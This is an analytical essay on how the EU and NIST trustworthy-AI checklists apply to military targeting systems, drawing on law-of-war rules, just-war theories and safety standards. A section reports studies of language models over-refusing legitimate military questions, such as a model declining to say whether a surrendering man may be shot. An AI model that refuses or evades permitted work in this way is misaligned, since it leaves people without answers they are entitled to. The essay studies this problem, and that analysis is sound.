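# Trustworthy AI checklists and systems designed to kill

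## What the EU and NIST checklists ask, and which systems they were written for

Governments, standards bodies and companies call artificial intelligence "trustworthy" if it is safe, fair, transparent and secure, and if somebody answers for what it does. Two of the best-known lists of these properties are the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a group of outside experts wrote, and the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's agency for technical standards. Both were written mainly for civilian technology, in fields such as medicine and transport. Armed forces and arms manufacturers have since adopted such lists, or written their own, for systems that help to find and attack people.

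One such exercise took place at Airbus Defence and Space, which has worked on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European programme to link a new fighter aircraft with drones and with forces on land, at sea and in space. In *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, Azzano, Boria and seven other Airbus engineers applied the European list of questions to software for target detection, recognition and identification. The software picks out possible targets early in an attack, before anyone aims or fires. The engineers worked through two of the list's seven chapters, transparency and accountability, and found around 90% of the questions totally applicable.

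Suppose the software works as Airbus intended: it correctly identifies a vehicle with four soldiers inside, a pilot accepts the identification, and a missile kills all four. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the design team may have excellent answers about traceability and audit. Yet the European list rests on the principle, which the engineers reproduce, that AI systems should neither cause nor exacerbate harm to human beings. The engineers tried only two of the list's seven chapters and put off the rest, including the one on robustness and safety, so their trial did not reach the questions that distinguish a working system from a harmless one. Their summary nonetheless reports "full applicability" of the list. Two chapters are a weak basis for that claim, though the engineers do leave open whether defence needs a tailored version.

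### The European guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations, including one from Airbus. It published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. The group said trustworthy AI must comply with applicable laws, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust both technically and in its social setting. It wrote guidance only on ethics and robustness, and assumed compliance with the law. That assumption is reasonable for a shopping site but more awkward for a weapon, because the case for calling any killing permissible depends heavily on the law.

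The ethical part is based on four principles. Respect for human autonomy, as Azzano and colleagues explain it, starts from dignity, the idea that every person has a worth that no technology should diminish. Prevention of harm was quoted above. Fairness applies to the development, deployment and use of a system. Explicability means that developers are open about a system's purpose and capabilities and can, as far as possible, explain its decisions to the people directly or indirectly affected by them.

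From the principles the group derived seven requirements, which the European Commission summarises roughly as follows:

- human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and they supervise the system by approving its actions (in the loop), by watching and stepping in (on the loop) or by keeping overall command of it;
- technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong;
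- privacy and data governance: the developers protect personal data, look after its quality and control who has access to it;
- transparency: people can trace how the system reached a result, get an explanation suited to them, and know that they are dealing with an AI system;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible and involve the people with a stake in it;
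- societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, future generations among them, and its makers consider other living things too;
- accountability: somebody is responsible for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and people whom it wrongs can obtain redress.

According to its summary, the robustness requirement is meant to minimize "unintentional harm". That phrase does not cover harm that someone intends and a system inflicts on request, as a weapon does. Such harm plainly falls under the principle the requirement is based on, which is the prevention of harm.

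To make the requirements usable, the group added a list of questions, 131 in the first version. Organisations tried it between June and December 2019 and gave feedback through a survey and interviews. The revised version, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), appeared on 17 July 2020. Over 350 participants took part in the trial, according to the Commission's page for the list. ALTAI exists as a document and as a web tool. A team, ideally one that mixes technical, legal and other expertise, answers the questions requirement by requirement, using a glossary and explanatory notes. The tool then draws a radar diagram with a score for each of the seven requirements and gives recommendations for the weaker areas. Using ALTAI is voluntary, and the people who answer the questions are usually those who built or bought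 the system.

### How the list behaves on civilian ground

A small study from 2026 bears on how much people can learn from a completed assessment. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud applied the web tool to a product recommender on a Norwegian platform for buying and selling used goods. The platform's operator had bought the recommender off the shelf. It suggests products based on browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics, and its stakes are about as low as those of any AI system in commercial use.

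The three researchers, who specialised in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first read the ALTAI material together. Each tried out the chapter on human agency and oversight, and they compared notes to agree on how to interpret the questions. Each then assessed the recommender alone. Two senior employees of the platform, one a manager and one technical, produced a fourth assessment together.

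The four sets of scores differed widely. On transparency, the first analyst's answers gave a score of zero, the other two analysts' gave around 3, and the company's gave about 4. On fairness, the first analyst's score was also zero, and the third's was below 1. The second analyst scored most requirements at around 3. The company's own scores were high on privacy and transparency and between 1 and 1.5 on everything else. The assessors came close to agreeing only on technical robustness, where they found the recommender weak.

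The company's high transparency score is the oddest of these numbers, because its representatives could not answer several questions about the component's internals. They had bought the component and had never seen inside it. The tool made this worse because it has no "don't know" option and little room to mark a question as irrelevant, so assessors who lacked information had to guess. Tokas and colleagues attribute disagreement partly to differences in what assessors know, which better documentation would reduce, and partly to differences in values, which would remain because well-informed people can judge fairness or social impact differently. The study could not measure how much each contributed to the spread.

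The recommender study covered one case, a component of moderate importance, and the researchers warn that neither the scores nor the specific concerns carry over to critical fields. They think the list works best on systems that an organisation develops itself or knows fully through its supplier, that have clear boundaries, and whose use is serious enough for questions about safety and human oversight to be relevant. The tool had recommended a "stop button", which makes little sense for a system that suggests sofas. A target recogniser is easily serious enough, but it may well fail the other two conditions, since air forces buy their software from contractors and FCAS is by design a system of systems, in which it is hard to say where one component ends. If an air force presents a radar diagram as evidence that its targeting software is trustworthy, the study is a reason to ask who filled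 in the list and what they were allowed to see. The list worked better as an agenda for discussion. The researchers found that it led them to concerns they might have missed, even though the company called the exercise "very little useful" for judging the quality of its product.

### The NIST framework

Congress directed NIST to write its framework through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. The framework cites the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence among the calls for such work, so defence was part of its background.

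The European experts started from ethical principles, while NIST starts from risk, which it defines as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. Under this approach, a trustworthy system has characteristics that reduce risk. NIST names seven: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

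NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Validating a system means showing with objective evidence that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST also includes accuracy here, and wants developers to measure it with error rates on test data that resemble the conditions of real use. The organisation chooses the purpose against which all of these are judged. If that purpose is to kill enemy soldiers, a weapon that does so every time largely meets the requirements for validity and reliability.

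NIST gives safety its own entry and defines it in terms of danger to human life and health. A secure system keeps out people who would tamper with it or steal from it, and a resilient one recovers from shocks or at least degrades gracefully. NIST also distinguishes three terms that people tend to confuse. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how it reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. The agency is cautious about fairness, noting that standards differ between cultures and applications and that a system can remain unfair even after a developer reduces its bias.

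Most of these properties have a rough counterpart on the European list. The EU guidelines make human oversight and societal well-being requirements, whereas NIST covers them outside its list of properties, in its procedures and its account of who can be harmed. The European list puts accuracy and safety under one heading, but NIST separates them. This is useful for assessing weapons, because one can then ask how accurate a weapon is without also asking whether it endangers anybody.

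NIST also describes what an organisation should do, under four functions:

- govern: leaders set policies, assign roles, train staff and take responsibility for decisions about risk;
- map: the team records what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply, what it may cost and how people will oversee it, and then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead at all;
- measure: testers assess the system against the characteristics and keep watching it once it is in use;
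- manage: the organisation ranks the risks, deals with the most serious and plans for incidents.

Governing runs through the other three functions, and an organisation repeats the cycle over the system's life. NIST says the actions under these functions are not a checklist, so only its list of characteristics can be called one.

Two features of the NIST framework matter more for a weapon than for ordinary software. The first is that NIST prescribes no risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation will bear to meet its objectives. Laws, professional rules and the organisation itself set that level. NIST also says that the characteristics of trustworthy AI can conflict, that they rarely all apply in every setting, and that measuring a trade-off does not settle how to resolve it. An army could therefore follow the framework faithfully and still choose for itself how many mistaken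 killings are tolerable. The second feature, which restricts that choice, is that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks, until the organisation can manage them. NIST's examples of such risks include severe harm that is actually occurring. Read literally, that includes every successful use of a weapon. A military reader would have to reply that "unacceptable" refers only to harm to the wrong people, but the framework does not make that distinction.

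The framework is voluntary, and NIST calls it a living document, with a formal review due no later than 2028. NIST added a companion volume on generative AI in July 2024. A year later, in its AI Action Plan, the White House called for revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, which would mostly affect the parts about fairness and society. Tokas and colleagues still cited version 1.0 in 2026.

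### Whether the lists apply to weapons

The only binding text related to these checklists is the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose recitals cite the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines. The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation involved is a ministry, a private contractor or any other kind. The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion. If an army lends a recognition program to the police, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

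Recital 24 gives the reasons. Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. Defence policy is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered the more appropriate framework for AI "in the context of the use of lethal force". These reasons concern who may legislate and in which body of law, and they leave open whether the seven requirements make sense for weapons.

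The guidelines themselves have no such exclusion. They are voluntary and meant for anyone who develops or uses AI. In a short passage on critical concerns, the experts discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems. They worried about an unprecedented arms race and battlefields where people have given up almost all control, and they backed a September 2018 European Parliament resolution that called for an international ban. Agence Europe's *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* reports that, a few months after the guidelines, the same 52 experts used their policy recommendations to oppose lethal weapons, mass surveillance and the rating of citizens. It would therefore be odd to read the list as a way for an autonomous weapon to earn the group's approval. The passage does not cover software that proposes targets to a human pilot.

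NIST describes its framework as non-sector-specific and "use-case agnostic", for organisations of all sizes and in all sectors, and excludes no uses. Its examples, however, are civilian. NIST advises developers to take cues on safety from transportation and healthcare, and its examples of unfairness concern people with disabilities and people without good access to digital technology. Military developers can use the framework, but little of it is written with weapons in mind.

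### Lethal systems and the law of war

How far the experts' worry reaches depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) uses a broad definition: a weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. This includes some weapons already in service. A draft resolution of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe starts from the same definition but narrows it by excluding remote-controlled weapons and automatic weapons that follow a programmed process. Phillips notes that the Red Cross refined its wording in 2021 to describe a weapon that a person activates or launches and that then selects its target from what its sensors detect. The autonomous weapons that matter for the checklists are therefore those that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched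 them on.

Many systems that help to kill people are not autonomous in this sense. The Airbus recogniser is one, as long as a human decides whether to fire. The wider term "lethal system" covers any weapon that uses AI to find, select or attack people, as well as software whose output directly guides such an attack. The puzzle about harm arises for all lethal systems. Having a human decide to fire changes who is responsible for the four deaths in the vehicle, but the software has still contributed to them, as its makers intended.

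The AI Act's recital defers to international humanitarian law, also known as the law of war. Three rules of this law come up often in arguments about lethal systems, and they are stated most fully in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts two of these rules, distinction and proportionality, as binding.

Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Engineers find it congenial partly because it resembles a sorting task, but people can move between the categories. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. A system trained to recognise uniforms and rifles can apply only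 part of this rule.

Proportionality limits the harm that an attack on a lawful target may do to civilians nearby. Azzano and colleagues describe it somewhat loosely as damage to civilians in proportion to the military aim. The treaty forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates. It sets no numerical limit, so two expected civilian deaths might be within the rule if the target is a rocket launcher firing on a town, and outside it if the target is a parked supply lorry. The deaths of enemy fighters do not count in this assessment, and this is where the law of war differs most from the checklists. The European principle of preventing harm protects human beings, and NIST counts harm to individuals, with no exception in either for enemy soldiers.

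Under the rule of precautions, people who plan and decide on attacks must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. These duties fall on people, and the ICRC concludes that the law requires a minimum of human control over weapons and so limits their autonomy.

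Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) list three main arguments against machines that select and attack targets by themselves: they could not comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution; they would leave a gap in accountability; and they would violate human dignity. The compliance argument weakens if machines get better at telling soldiers from civilians, but the dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never attacked the wrong person.

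## Harmlessness in a system whose purpose is to harm

A weapon that never attacked the wrong person would still fail both checklists if one took their wording on harm literally. Under the EU guidelines' principle of prevention of harm, AI systems should "neither cause nor exacerbate harm or otherwise adversely ...". According to NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the American framework's chapter on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, they should "not under defined conditions, lead to a state in which human life ...". NIST took this wording from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness that two international standards bodies published in 2022.

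Together these texts support a short argument:

1. A trustworthy AI system does not endanger human life.
2. A weapon that works endangers human life.
3. Therefore no AI weapon that works is trustworthy.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to call a weapon trustworthy has to reject or amend a premise. Working weapons endanger life almost by definition. The political philosopher Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, defines weapons as things designed specifically to harm another party. This includes missiles but excludes butter knives, which can be used to stab someone but weren't designed for it.

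NIST's wording suggests two quick ways to reconcile safety with a weapon's purpose, but neither is satisfactory. The first is to define the conditions narrowly. NIST asks for safety under "defined conditions", and an engineer could choose storage, transport and loading. A missile that never explodes in its crate would then count as safe. This protects the people who carry the crate, but it ignores the missile's intended use. The second is to drop safety from the list for weapons, since not every characteristic has to apply everywhere. But NIST also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and asks for the most thorough risk management where people could die. It would be strange to waive the safety requirement for the products most likely to kill, and doing so would also remove the crews' protection.

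The remaining option is to keep the harmlessness requirement but change which harms count. One can count only unintended harm, count only wrongful harm, or compare the harm with what would have happened without the system.

### Counting only unintended harm

The US military prefers to count unintended harm. In October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense and was then chaired by Eric Schmidt, proposed five principles for military AI. Its supporting document, *AI Principles*, says the last principle, "governable", requires systems to fulfil their function while "possessing the ability to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption". People or automatic mechanisms must also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, especially escalation.

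The Board was frank about why it included the word "unintended". In discussing bias, it wrote that the department "already intends to inflict harm on adversaries, when legal and ethical", and that using AI for this does not change the framework. The Board worried instead that AI systems would fail, as it expected them to, sometimes in surprising ways and especially outside the conditions they were built for. Designers should therefore catalogue the possible failures, build systems that operators can interrupt or isolate, and make a system halt or refer back to a human when it leaves its intended domain. A footnote adds that "harm" can also mean harm to the department's own infrastructure, communications or ability to conduct operations. A crashed radio network can therefore count as harm under this principle, although the intended killing of an enemy soldier does not.

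The Board stopped short of requiring a complete off switch. It feared that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department, which already has weapons without AI that nobody can recall after a certain point.

The Board cited the US Navy's nuclear-powered warships as an example of a good safety culture. These ships have sailed for more than five decades and 162 million miles without a reactor accident. Most people would call this an excellent safety record and would not count the people killed by the ships' missiles against it.

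The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives engineers a more exact version of the same idea. It covers a system from design to disposal. Its central term is "mishap", which the Department defines as an event or series of events "resulting in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap.

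In this method, a team lists the hazards and gives each a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E. Severity 1, "catastrophic", includes any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Probability A is "frequent", and E is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A sixth level, F, is for eliminated hazards. A matrix converts each pair into a risk level. A frequent catastrophe, 1A, is a high risk, and an improbable one is a medium risk. The team first tries to remove the hazard by redesign. If that fails, it makes the mishap less severe or less likely, then adds protective devices, then warnings, and finally relies on signs, training and protective equipment. An official has to accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it.

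This procedure would put a missile's intended effect in the worst cell of the matrix, because a death is catastrophic and happens nearly every time the missile works, which makes it frequent. Only the word "unintentional" in the definition of a mishap excludes it. The department's definition of "safety" has no such restriction and requires freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury and so on. No weapon meets that definition, so the standard's definition of safety raises the original puzzle, which its definition of a mishap avoids.

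In the conference slides *MIL-STD-882E*, Rodriguez (2012), a consultant at Booz Allen Hamilton, explains some of the drafters' choices. They put "unplanned" into the definition of a hazard to emphasise that mishaps are typically not planned. They also extended "mishap" to the harmful environmental effects of planned events, for the practical reason that environmental specialists could then use the same method. If an air force bombs a fuel depot and the fuel pollutes a river, the pollution is a mishap but the deaths of the guards are not. So the drafters were able to include harm from planned events when they wanted to. This wording dates from May 2012, and AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, gives 27 September 2023 as the standard's latest date.

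Counting only unintended harm protects crews, mechanics and people who live near a test range, and it gives engineers something they can measure. But planners also foresee deaths that they do not want. Leveringhaus contrasts Tim, who bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, with Tom, who bombs a munitions factory and knows that people nearby will die. Tom does not intend their deaths, since he could destroy the factory just as well if nobody lived there. The Defense Innovation Board did not settle whether such deaths count as the "unintended harm" that a governable system must avoid. If they do, the principle is stricter than the law of war, which allows such deaths as long as they are not excessive. If they do not, "unintended" means "unexpected", and the safety assessment omits any death that the planners included in their estimate.

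A worse difficulty is that people can intend terrible things. Suppose a regime orders a weapon to kill its prisoners, and the weapon kills all of them and nobody else. It has caused no unintended harm. For the people it targets, a weapon that is safe in this sense is just one that does what its owner wants, a property that already appears on NIST's list as reliability.

### Counting only wrongful harm

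Philosophers of war ask whether the intended killing is acceptable. They call a person liable to attack if, because of that person's actions or role, attacking them would not wrong them. A weapon would then count as harmless if it harmed only liable people and perhaps a few others whom the attacker is permitted to endanger.

The classic account is Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). As Leveringhaus sets it out, combatants have no moral claim against being killed by the other side, but non-combatants do. A combatant need not have done anything particular to lose this claim. Soldiers are instruments of their state, and they often die because they were in the wrong place. Walzer applies the same rule to both sides because soldiers are not responsible for their leaders' decision to go to war. Civilians may be killed only as a side effect, and only if the attacker takes due care, does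 not intend their deaths or use them as a means, and does not cause deaths that are excessive in relation to the good achieved.

Jeff McMahan rejects the symmetry between the two sides, most fully in *Killing in War* (2009). In his view, people become liable to be killed through moral responsibility for an unjust threat. A soldier who defends her country against an invasion threatens the invaders, but the threat is just, so she keeps her right not to be killed. Likewise, a bank guard who draws a gun on a robber does not give the robber a right to shoot him. McMahan does not want the law to follow this principle directly, because nearly every army believes in its own cause and would claim the permission to kill for itself.

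Seth Lazar raised a well-known difficulty for McMahan in 2010. Many soldiers contribute very little to an unjust war, and many civilians contribute something through their taxes and work. If slight responsibility makes a person liable to be killed, many civilians become targets. If liability requires heavy responsibility, many soldiers may not be targeted, and even a just war becomes very hard to fight.

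A machine would have to judge quite different things under these accounts. Uniforms, weapons and positions are at least evidence of who is a combatant in Walzer's sense. Leveringhaus thought in 2022 that no machine could reliably make this judgement about individuals, and found it hard to see how one ever could. Machine vision and reasoning have improved a great deal since then, so it is unwise to rely much on that forecast. Better sensors are of little use for McMahan's criterion, because whether a man with a rifle is liable depends on why there is a war, what he knows about it and how he came to be there.

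Counting only wrongful harm changes the European principle more than it may seem to, because a missile that kills a soldier who is liable to attack still harms him, even though it does not wrong him. Liability also does not permit every kind of harm. Leveringhaus points out that burning a soldier to death with a flamethrower would be excessive if a shot would remove the threat, and that international law bans blinding lasers. He also notes that soldiers have often declined, out of pity or mercy, to fire on enemies they were permitted to kill, and that this can be the better choice.

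An engineer's main objection is that liability depends on facts outside the weapon. Suppose two armies on opposite sides of a border have identical missiles with identical test results. If McMahan is right, one army's missiles may kill only people who are liable while the other's wrong every soldier they hit, and no test of the missiles can detect the difference. NIST leaves some room for this, since it ties the characteristics to the context of use and asks readers to judge whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose at all. But a manufacturer that certifies a missile years before a war cannot make that judgement for the war.

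### Comparing harm with an alternative

In many fields people accept something dangerous because the alternative is worse, as when surgeons injure patients to heal them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin applied this reasoning to weapons in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Systems* (2009). A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. Unlike human soldiers, it does not panic or take revenge. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved to be treated with dignity and respect. If a machine would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces, sending it reduces harm. Leveringhaus calls this humanitarian claim the main ethical argument for autonomous weapons, and observes that the usual objections, about responsibility or dignity, do not address it directly.

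Arkin's argument satisfies only half of the European sentence, because a weapon that lowers the death toll does not "exacerbate" harm but still causes some. The argument also relies on the views about liability, because it is civilian deaths that Arkin wants to reduce. If enemy soldiers' deaths counted too, a weapon's effectiveness at killing them would count against it.

So far the evidence consists mainly of human failings and plausible reasons why machines might avoid them. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a way to measure how ready a weapon is. The paper had funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and two of its co-authors are from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The researchers start from the claim that the weapon acts ethically and break it down into smaller claims until they reach ones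 that observations can confirm. They then rate how ethically difficult a mission is and how capable the weapon is, and run many simulated variants of the mission to see what the weapon does. In their example, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack, with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a lone taxi to the south.

The result is a score for each of five principles. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it just meets the law as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers show the percentage improvement over that minimum. Letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for actively trying to reduce civilian deaths, even if this somewhat hinders the mission.

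This may well be useful to a commander, but it does not test Arkin's original claim, because the score's baseline is the legal minimum rather than the performance of human soldiers. A drone that scores 3 might still kill more civilians than a good human crew would, and one that scores 1 might kill fewer than a frightened crew. Testing the claim would require running human crews and machines through the same missions and counting the civilians each killed. Arkin and colleagues describe a scoring method that is still under development, and they report no such comparison and no casualty figures.

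Leveringhaus disputes the humanitarian argument on several grounds, though he does not think it hopeless. He argues that autonomous weapons will not replace soldiers one for one, because people will still have to fight among civilians and tell them from enemies, so human errors and crimes will continue there. In 2022 he doubted that machines at that stage of development would do any better than people. He also argues that a fully armed machine that goes wrong can do far more damage than any single soldier. He regards it as a real loss that a machine following its programming cannot refuse to kill at the point of attack, as a soldier can, but he thinks a large enough saving of lives could justify that loss.

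His remarks on precision weapons suggest a further problem, which is deciding what to compare a weapon with. Some have suggested that armies which trust a weapon's precision use it in places where they would otherwise have held back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers make 100 attacks and kill 10 civilians in total. A machine that kills half as many per attack, but makes an army willing to attack 300 times, kills 15. An advocate who calls the machine safer per attack and a critic who calls it more dangerous over a whole campaign are both correct, because "less harm" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the alternative.

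### Four cases

The first example is an interceptor that destroys only incoming rockets. Apart from falling debris, it endangers nobody when it works, so the argument at the start of this section hardly applies to it, and it passes on all three ways of counting. If it mistakes an aircraft for a missile, that is a mishap as the US standard defines the term. US Patriot batteries made this mistake twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three British and American airmen. An interceptor that works perfectly is a problem only on McMahan's view. If it shields an aggressor's launch sites, it helps an unjust attack continue, even though it never kills anyone.

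The Pentagon's definitions are harder to apply when a family is wrongly identified. Suppose a missile hits the room the operator chose, but the people inside are parents and children whom the software had marked as fighters. The deaths may be "unintentional", because the operator meant to kill the people in that room but did not mean to kill a family. But a hazard is defined as something that leads to an "unplanned" event, and the strike was planned. A sensible safety engineer would list misidentification as a hazard, though the wording does not clearly require it.

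Nobody in the room was liable to attack on any account of liability, even if the operator has a good excuse. The comparative approach counts the family as one error in an error rate, and the weapon can still pass if soldiers would have made such mistakes more often. A defender of this approach can reply that every family in the war zone, including this one, faced a lower risk beforehand. That is a serious answer if the risk really did fall for all of them and the errors do not cluster in one group.

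The views diverge sharply over a flawless weapon in a war of aggression, one that obeys every command, kills only enemy soldiers and causes no unintended harm. On Walzer's account, it wrongs none of the soldiers it kills, and the crime belongs to the leaders who started the war. McMahan would say that it wrongs every defender it kills. It saves civilian lives compared with a less precise weapon in the same war, but it is a disaster compared with no war, and its precision may make the invasion easier to launch. I think most readers will find it strange to call this weapon harmless, yet two of the three approaches can easily do so.

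The last case is a munition that often fails to explode and injures civilians years later. Counting unintended harm works best here because nobody wants the failures, engineers can measure how often they happen, and the Pentagon's standard covers a system's life up to disposal. Leveringhaus fears that autonomous weapons could become a similar legacy, much more combat-ready than an old landmine, because nobody may know how to switch off a submarine hiding in the high seas. The Board's demand that people be able to deactivate a system is a direct response to this kind of danger.

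The verdict on the munition is less certain under the liability test. The farmer who steps on it was never liable to attack, but an attacker may sometimes endanger such people as a side effect, so the verdict depends on whether the attacker took due care. An army that knew the failure rate and had a more reliable munition in stock would struggle to argue that it took due care. A comparison with a large bomb depends on how long harm is counted, since the munition may look better on the day of the attack and much worse after ten years.

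### Refusals by language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, also train them to be harmless, and some of these models now have military users. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a harmless assistant as one that avoids offensive and discriminatory language and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, such as building a bomb. This rule is reasonable for an assistant that talks to strangers, but making and using bombs is part of an army's ordinary work. Johns, Jin and colleagues report in *ARMOR 2025* (2026) that the usual safety tests also leave out military situations and look for toxicity, misinformation, bias and misuse.

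Two studies from 2026 measured how often models refuse military questions, with very different results. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without AI assistance. The veterans aimed for questions that soldiers would often ask but that a model was likely to refuse. DeepSeek R1 refused least, at 25.8%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused most, at 98.2%. Some models also dodged questions by answering in generalities or changing the subject, in up to 21.3% of cases.

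The researchers classified the answers by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and then using another model to identify the type of refusal. They had earlier tried using that model alone, but it often labeled full answers as refusals, typically because the content triggered its own safety training.

Johns and colleagues gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. One question describes a target whose destruction will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer combines the rules of proportionality and precautions. The best models averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%. Refusal rates reached at most 1.7%.

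The difference comes largely from the questions. The veterans chose theirs to provoke refusals, whereas Johns and colleagues had screened theirs to avoid violence. GPT-5 Mini, which was tested in both studies, averaged 94.3% correct answers on the questions about rules and refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. The 98.2% figure therefore does not estimate how often a soldier would be refused in a normal day's work, and the 1.7% figure does not show that models will help with fighting. Newer models have since replaced many of those in both studies, which is another reason not to rely on the exact rates.

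FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military model must never refuse a legitimate question. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also offer outsiders only one of their three sets of refusal questions, and a model wrote that set. But they are right that a blanket rule against violent topics treats a soldier who wants to defend a base against terrorists much like a terrorist.

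Legitimate requests are hard to identify. A question about how to ambush a convoy looks the same whether an army officer or an insurgent types it, and a public chatbot usually has no way to check who is asking. Even confirming that the user was a soldier would not establish whether the convoy was a lawful target, let alone whose war was just. Developers have to choose between refusing some people with good reasons and helping some with bad ones. A high refusal rate on such questions may be right for a public service, but it would make the model nearly useless to an army.

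Refusing can also do harm. Johns and colleagues found that refusals tended to concentrate in high-stakes areas, such as when a unit may attack and how it must treat detainees. In their tests, expressions such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of the refusals, even though the questions concerned the limits on the use of force. If a soldier asks whether he may fire on a man with his hands up, a model that declines to discuss shooting people fails to tell him that he may not.

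## Fairness in the use of force

A weapon could kill very few civilians and still make more mistakes about some groups than others. It might wrongly identify men in one district as targets ten times as often as men in the next, or miss a gesture of surrender that was rare in the country where engineers collected its training data. Both checklists have an entry for fairness, which in civilian life mostly concerns software that turns people down for loans, jobs or benefits. In war, fairness has at least four meanings, and the checklists cover only two.

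### Four meanings

The most familiar complaint is that one side has drones and the other has rifles. The law of war does not require a fair fight. It bans certain weapons and treacherous tricks, such as pretending to surrender, but an army may ambush, outnumber and outrange its enemy. The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in 2002 that soldiers may kill each other because each side puts the other at risk, so an army that faces no danger begins to lose this permission. The philosopher Bradley Strawser answered in 2010 that nobody should bear a risk that achieves nothing, and that an army fighting justly should use a drone wherever it works as well as a crewed aircraft. Who is right depends largely on what makes a soldier liable to be killed. On McMahan's view, a just defender owes an aggressor no chance to shoot back, but Kahn's worry is serious for anyone who agrees with Walzer that soldiers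 on both sides have an equal right to kill.

Fairness can also mean non-discrimination. The law of war prohibits "adverse distinction", which means treating people worse because of race, religion, sex, political opinion or similar criteria. The fullest study of how this rule bears on AI is *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published in 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An army breaks the rule if it withholds food from some prisoners because of their sexual orientation, and perhaps also if it serves everyone the same meal when some prisoners' religion forbids it. A difference in treatment is arbitrary if it leaves people worse off than others in a relevantly similar situation because of such a characteristic and has no objective and reasonable justification. The rule clearly protects people whom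 a party to the conflict holds in its power, but whether it also governs attacks is unsettled. The rule of war that most resembles the checklists' entry on fairness may therefore not apply to targeting.

Fairness might instead mean that all civilians run an equal risk from a system's errors. Suppose a recogniser wrongly marks as targets 1 in 100 civilians in the hills and 1 in 1,000 on the coast, because hill people carry rifles to guard their sheep. The hill people run ten times the risk, even though nobody chose to treat them worse and they may have the same race and religion as the people on the coast.

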